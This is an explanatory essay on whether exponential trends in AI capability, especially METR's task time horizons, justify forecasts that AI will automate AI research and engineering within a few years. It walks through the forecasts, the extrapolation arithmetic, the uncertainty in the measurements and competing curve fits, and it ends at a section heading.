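# Do exponential-growth arguments justify forecasts that AI will take over research and engineering work within a few years?

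## What do the forecasts say, and what argument lies behind them?

AI R&D is the research and engineering that goes into building better AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments, data and training runs. The companies that do this work now hand a growing part of it to AI systems, and several forecasters expect those systems to do most or all of it at some point between 2027 and 2030. Full automation of AI R&D means that AI systems can do all of this work without human researchers. People who expect it soon usually extend a measured trend in what AI can do, and add that progress will speed up further as AI improves AI.

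The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A SAR exists, roughly, once a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

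Even this group adopted these dates only recently. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was a scenario built around 2027 because its authors considered that the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought success as likely as not, fell somewhat later. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, still gave only even odds of a SAR before 2029. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason the group changed its mind. METR evaluates AI systems from outside the companies. Lifland and colleagues calculated from its estimates that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. Outsiders can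 check the step from METR's estimates to the new dates, but they can check much less of the basis for the estimates themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, appeared three days after the AI Futures update. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist, now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a big reason he changed his mind.

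OpenAI has a public target for automating AI research. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached the intern goal and was making strong progress towards an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It wants that system to work under human supervision.

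Other forecasters give later dates, which vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. A sceptical reply by Tadepalli (2026) is titled *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. AI researchers gave much later dates in a large 2023 survey. Their median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Those answers are three years old, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts of the past 18 months had predicted slower progress than occurred.

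### What AI researchers and engineers do

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at chemistry. Somebody decides whether the idea deserves time and computing power. If it does, the researcher designs a test, writes the code, assembles the data, and trains two small models, one on the old mix and one on the new. Runs crash or drift, so somebody watches them and repairs what breaks. The researcher then analyzes whether the new model is better, whether the difference is noise, and whether it would hold at a hundred times the size. The researcher reports the result, and the team decides whether to include the change in the next big training run.

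Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is the American government's catalogue of occupations, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found far too coarse for the purpose. Much of the work is ordinary engineering; Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts writing code and setting up infrastructure as engineering. But the steps depend on one another, and a failure at any of them can hold up the whole R&D loop. Automation has reached them unevenly. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by Epoch AI's categories and found that use had grown for every kind of research activity between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

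### Exponential growth, and two ways to put a number on ability

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If AI systems can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that length doubles every four months, they will complete 8-hour tasks after one year, 64-hour tasks after two, and 512-hour tasks after three, which is about three months of full-time work. Someone who saw only the first year and expected the length to keep growing by 7 hours a year would predict 22 hours after three years.

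On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 8, 64 and 512 lie on a straight line and a ruler is enough to extend it. In symbols, a measure that stands at L₀ today and doubles every d months reaches the level L after

d × log₂(L / L₀) months.

With a doubling time of four months, going from 1 hour to 512 hours takes nine doublings, or 36 months. A target eight times higher adds three doublings, or one year. Changing the doubling time to seven months has a larger effect, since the original nine doublings then take 63 months, 27 months longer.

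The length of task in this example is what METR calls a time horizon. The other common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, and it stops being informative once the best models come close to full marks. To compare models across such gaps, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which a model ranks higher for doing well on harder tests. The method treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of its ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

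expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, one fit can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, and an old model and a new one get comparable numbers even if they share no benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale by convention, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. These scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and "doubling the ECI" has no meaning. A steady trend in the index is a fixed number of points per year, so to forecast exponential growth from it, a forecaster must first relate points to something that can double, such as the speed at which researchers work. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, with hundreds of mostly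 private benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### A ladder of milestones

"AI will automate AI research" does not mean the same thing in all the forecasts above. The table lists the milestones from least to most demanding.

| Milestone | What it means | Reports and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most code | People decide what the code should do and answer for it | Reached: over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026 (Chan and colleagues) |
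| AI completes assigned tasks | AI carries out a well-defined piece of work that a person sets | Reached in September 2026, for tasks of up to a few days (OpenAI) |
| AI leads projects | AI takes months of work from a broad request to a result; people set priorities and approve | March 2028 (OpenAI); mid-2028 (Chan and colleagues) |
| Full automation of AI R&D | AI does all of the work without human researchers | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); within a couple of years (Patel); under 50% for 2027 (Mowshowitz) |
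| Replacement of the workforce | AI can do, or does, everybody else's work too | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues); by 2030 (Patel); 2047 or 2116 (the survey in Sarma and colleagues) |

The mid-2028 date comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They extended METR's time-horizon trend to projects of several months and called the result tentative. They thought the arrival of full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously", but did not give a date for it.

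Some of the forecasts disagree more than their dates suggest, because they refer to different milestones. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is later than the AI Futures Project's 2027, even though it is for an easier milestone, an automated researcher that works under supervision while people presumably still choose the direction. OpenAI's date is also a target, which a company may set with some margin, rather than a probability estimate.

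The exact wording of a milestone also matters. The AI Futures Project has an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, defined it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point while its engineers were still very valuable, because the definition only requires that losing the AI would be worse than losing them. The SAR definition is stricter, because the automated researchers must work without humans, but it also allows for humans and AI together doing better than AI alone.

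A company could also report that AI leads nearly all its AI R&D work and still be some way from full automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI R&D the AI itself performs. By Anthropic's own count, which Patel cites, its model Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is also rating 4 on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation, where it means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Only rating 5, "autonomous", removes most of the human's role.

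Forecasts vary most on when AI will be able to do all human work, partly because definitions differ. The survey's 2047 date is for when machines can do every task better than people, while its 2116 date also requires employers to have put them to work. Sarma and colleagues note that different wording of the same question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. They also found that substantial disagreement remains even when people share both definitions and data.

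One such dispute is over whether automating AI research would lead to automating everything else. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans, and that the world will be transformed very shortly afterwards. Tadepalli objects to inferring the second claim from the first. He points out that people with long timelines tend to think progress beyond AI research depends on outside factors, such as data from other fields, and that METR's findings at Anthropic have no bearing on this. The objection is sound, but limited. It counts against the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI but does not affect the forecast of a SAR in 2027.

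### The argument in four premises

The feedback idea is older than any of the trend lines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, in an essay on "the first ultraintelligent machine", argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The modern argument adds measurements, and with them dates:

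1. Some measured ability of AI systems has been growing exponentially.
2. The growth will continue until the date in question.
3. A certain level of the measure amounts to doing the job.
4. Automation then speeds up further progress.

A forecast that AI will do AI research by a given year needs all of the first three claims. In the formula above, the record of past growth supplies today's level L₀ and the doubling time d, and the claim that growth will continue at the same rate lets the forecaster hold d fixed. The claim that a certain level is enough to do the job supplies the target L, which the forecaster needs to get a date from the trend.

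L has the least support of the three. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, and points out that the tasks behind METR's time horizons miss much of what research involves, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who use the method, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then assuming, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

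The first premise uses "exponentially" loosely. Of three simple extrapolations in the November update by Lifland and colleagues, only one extends an exponential trend. It uses the speed-up that Anthropic's staff say they get from AI, and it reaches a SAR in mid-2028. Another extends a straight line in "research taste", the skill of judging which experiments are worth running, and reaches a SAR in July or September 2027. A third continues the shift of Anthropic's R&D tasks towards higher levels of automation and reaches a SAR in late 2027. An objection to exponential curves would therefore apply only to the first, while an objection to assuming that trends continue, or to the choice of finishing line, would apply to all three.

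Anthropic has sketched three possible futures, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and a different premise fails in each of the first two. In the first, the trend stalls because the curve levels off or energy and chips run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but a curve that will level off later can look the same at this stage. In the second, efficiency keeps rising but people keep control of the direction, so in practice AI advances no further than leading projects. Only the third reaches full self-improvement.

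That last future depends on premise 4. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They also describe frictions that could counteract this loop, including diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Someone who thinks these frictions will outweigh this feedback can still accept that AI will do all AI research by 2028, but would expect progress to continue at roughly its present pace.

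Premise 4 can also bring forward the forecast date of full automation, since partly automated research may already be faster. The AI Futures Project's results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The three extrapolations above model no further speed-up from automation and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model includes that feedback, and its median date for a SAR was February 2027 when the group kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The feedback explains only part of the difference, because those runs also tend to start from a higher level of research taste. The simple extrapolations also include some feedback, because they extend a recent pace of progress that, by METR's estimate, AI had already raised.

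## How is a date for automated research read off the time-horizon trend?

METR's time-horizon work supplies today's level L₀ and the doubling time d for the formula d × log₂(L / L₀). The resulting dates depend on how METR timed people and tested AI agents, and on choices each forecaster has to make.

### From timing people to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with a suite of 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A computer can score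 every task.

METR paid skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks, and timed them. They made over 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

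AI agents then tried the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it run code and use tools. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a competent person achieved. For each model METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

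This is a falling S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of t. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a 33% chance on one twice as long. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, as the task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

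In the last step, METR takes the models that were the best available at release, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so nothing in them makes the growth look exponential. In their re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) do not dispute the observed exponential growth, which they call "entirely empirical".

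The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a capable person new to the project, such as a freelancer, not how long the model works on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Almost all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ in other fields.

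### How fast the horizon has been doubling

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240) between 2019 and early 2025. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. They also saw signs of faster growth from 2024 onward, but had only seven leading models from that period.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, the same as the old suite's estimate by then. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

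Part of the faster recent growth came from changing the tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and a few that require judgement and have to be scored by people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that the results show the horizon still growing exponentially and doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 110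 days. That rate is between the two faster rates from January.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%.

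If everyone METR hired took twice as long as the people a forecaster has in mind would, every horizon is twice too long. On a logarithmic scale, this raises the whole line by one doubling but leaves its slope unchanged. An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and METR's public data cannot rule it out.

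Kwa and colleagues ran into an error of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, horizons seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times were annotators' estimates, which were too low, particularly for the easiest problems. That made the weaker models' horizons look too short and the later growth too fast. Growth could also look too fast if estimates for very long tasks are too high. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. The 3.6-month figure is therefore less certain than the small changes in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis might suggest.

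### How long the newest horizons are

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The first five rows come from the January suite's release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 after METR tested it.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
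| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The jump in the last column arises because Opus 4.6 failed few of METR's tasks, and METR needs many failed tasks to locate the length at which a model fails half the time. Of 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, many different curves fit the results about equally well, and they cross the 50% line at very different lengths. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally.

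METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to solving all of it. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite was meant to include more tasks that the best models could not yet solve. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks in that suite that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week, according to The Information.

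### The extrapolation, step by step

Forecasters often use a work-month as a target, which is 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, this takes about 500 days, which gives a date of June 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, this takes about 745 days, which gives February 2028. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings, which gives autumn 2028 at the faster rate and January 2030 at the slower one.

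The newest figures give similar dates. Starting from a 40-hour time horizon in November 2026, models need 2.1 doublings to reach a work-month and 5.6 to reach a work-year. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach a work-month in July 2027 and a work-year in the summer of 2028. At the old rate of 196 days per doubling, they would reach them around the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. These dates may be slightly late, because the model with the 40-hour horizon was already out when METR published the figure.

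The agreement between the two starting points is partly luck. If the horizon had grown from 12 hours at the 89-day rate, it would have passed 110 hours by 20 November. It would have reached 74 hours at the new 3.6-month rate, 55 at the 131-day rate, and 33 at the 196-day rate. A work week is closest to the result for the slowest rate. The comparison shows that a single model is a weak basis for a forecast. It doesn't show that growth has slowed, because the two measurements used different tasks and the first could be off by a factor of two or more.

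The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the doubling time is exactly 131 days, that range leaves 16 months of possible dates for a horizon of one work-month. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the work-month arrives in November 2027. If it was 66 hours, the work-month should have arrived in July 2026. Kwa and colleagues avoided some of this noise by extending the line fitted to all the models instead of starting from the latest one. Their central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. Starting from o3 alone, which was above the line, would have given the end of 2028 at the same doubling time.

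The date given by Kwa and colleagues has since moved about two years earlier, mainly because later data favour a shorter doubling time. They had allowed for this possibility, and when they extended only the 2024–2025 trend, they put half the probability in 2027 or earlier. Choosing which period to extend is still a matter of judgement. A short, recent period reflects how AI companies build models now, while a long one averages out lucky releases and temporary bursts. The measurements put the doubling time between three and seven months. That range is narrow for technology forecasting, but it still means AI could reach a time horizon of one work-year anywhere from late 2027 to early 2030.

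These calculations also assume that each further doubling of the horizon is about as hard as the last. METR's curve treats a task's difficulty for AI as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the existing task suite by estimating the curve's shape from the data. They found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so AI got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the straight line fit well. They see no reason to expect the same line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If month-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could pass through that range in a single release. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall there even while the models keep improving at the same pace.

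### What a higher success rate costs

The dates so far assume a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Requiring 80% success therefore adds log₂(720 / 70) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or about 15 months at 131 days each.

This penalty depends on β, the steepness of the curve. In the formula above, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β). The divisor is 4 when β is 1. For Opus 4.6 it is 10, which implies a β of about 0.6. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons only 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones, with almost the same doubling time (204 days against 207). The similar doubling times are the usual justification for extending both trend lines at the same rate. The wider gap for Opus 4.6 could mean that the 80% horizon has begun to grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, or only that the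 model's 50% figure is too high.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and its title suggests a simple explanation. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or only 1.6 doublings shorter. The measured gap for Opus 4.6 is three times as large. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, so the model fails at some fairly short ones.

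The table applies each choice to the same model, Opus 4.6, and counts forward from February 2026. All dates are based on the assumption that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work-year, 50% success | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
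| Work-month, 80% success | 7.2 | November 2027 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| Work-year, 80% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a much higher 80% time horizon, 26.7 hours for September 2026, but the figure comes from a reconstruction based on ECI scores, not from a METR measurement.

Forecasters cannot determine by measurement which success rate to require, because that depends on how the work is organised. If a failed attempt uses few resources and is easy to recognise, a company can discard it, and a 50% success rate may be enough. The required rate is higher if an error could go unnoticed until a large training run has failed. Retrying also helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, because a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again.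 Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

There is hardly any evidence about time horizons at very high reliability. The curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR does not report such figures. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely.

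### How long a task counts as research

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people given a month per task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Both reasons are based on what a month of work involves rather than on the trend. Kwa and colleagues also noted that their forecast was for a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is narrower than what Ngo had described.

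Other forecasters have chosen much longer targets. Until April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo required a time horizon of three years for an Automated Coder. Raising the target from one month to three years adds 5.2 doublings, which delays the forecast date by 22 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days and by 33 months if it doubles every 196 days. This delay is longer than the one from requiring 80% success instead of 50%.

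The date also depends on whether a month of work means a month for someone who already knows the project or for a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues had maintainers of METR's own software and outside contractors make the same small set of real fixes to it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If a month of AI research means a month for someone who knows the project, it could equal 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, which would require 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings. The gap is probably smaller for long projects, because newcomers learn as they work.

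A long target also has to be a single task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It is unclear how much of AI research is like that. If managers or AI systems can break most projects into pieces of a day or two, a horizon of a week might already be enough for much of the work. If the hard part is pursuing one investigation coherently for a year, the work-year is the right target and may even be too short.

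## Can the data tell exponential growth from growth that will level off?

All the dates above assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the target, though it can't do so forever. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid (an S-curve), but calls this an annoying talking point. A forecast for 2028 can still be right if growth doesn't slow until 2035, so the useful question is whether anyone can predict the slowdown.

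### An S-curve before it bends

A logistic curve with the ceiling K follows the formula

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the bend, when the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as K × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. The gap between the two is easy to state: at any moment, the logistic curve is lower than the exponential by the fraction L/K, the share of the ceiling it has already reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, and at the bend it is 50% lower.

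The table shows a time horizon that starts at 1 hour and at first doubles every four months.

| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, put the usual error in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. After two years, the three curves in the table are still within a factor of two of one another, but a year later the highest is six times the lowest. Measuring many models reduces the error, but the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a slightly slower exponential can match a curve that has started to level off. For example, an exponential that doubles every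 four and a half months would also reach 39 hours in month 24.

The ceiling is especially hard to estimate because it affects the data only through this gap between the S-curve and the exponential. When the horizon is 10 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the curve by 1% and a ceiling of 10,000 hours lowers it by 0.1%. The essay's example of an S-curve is the total number of cases in an epidemic. Epidemiologists know in advance that the number of people infected cannot exceed the population, but nobody has a comparable upper limit for AI.

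### A bend in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the curve may already have passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

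Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each group measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so the few most recent models almost entirely determine the curve. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 60, but this would add no more to the total error than missing GPT-5's horizon by two minutes. By this measure, the error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimise this error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

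They also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, companies have trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ge and colleagues treated this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights, and reasoning counts as zero for older models. In the fitted version, base ability reaches its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and reasoning ability reaches its own in June 2026. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can drive growth as an old one levels off, and the product can look exponential throughout. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several evenly spaced logistic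 curves keeps growing until the last curve reaches its inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, "if breakthroughs stop happening, then exponential progress will end."

Models released since then have not followed either curve. A logistic curve can double only once after its bend. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR measured o3's horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that bent between their releases should level off at about 4 hours. Before the paper appeared, METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR's January 2026 task suite raised GPT-5's figure by 55%, which would raise the ceiling to about 6 hours. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours, and by November recent models were finishing 40-hour tasks.

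The model with separate base and reasoning abilities took longer to fail. Its projection stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives roughly 7 hours by then. If base ability was nearly flat by that point, reasoning could add less than one more doubling, which puts the ceiling below about 14 hours. The 40-hour tasks come from a different suite, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

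The model allows for new breakthroughs, so a defender could reply that another has arrived since. But if any continued growth can be attributed to a new breakthrough, the hypothesis no longer predicts when growth will stop. Ge and colleagues left it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect more breakthroughs. They also said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make their own forecast. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of premature announcements that AI progress was levelling off.

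### Four shapes that fit equally well

The more modest claim, that METR's data fit several shapes, has better support. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) modelled each AI's ability on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in hours. He compared the straight line with three alternatives: a quadratic curve, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a curve with a ceiling. All four fitted the results on METR's January suite about equally well. The table gives his average dates for 50% success.

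| Shape of growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential in hours) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (superexponential in hours) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly faster power law would probably fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although the longer record had a visible kink that no smooth curve fitted well. When the power law was allowed to slow down or speed up, the best fit sped up. The data therefore showed no sign of a gradual slowdown, but a curve that levels off below one month fitted them about as well as one that keeps growing.

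### When equal multiples of time are not equal steps

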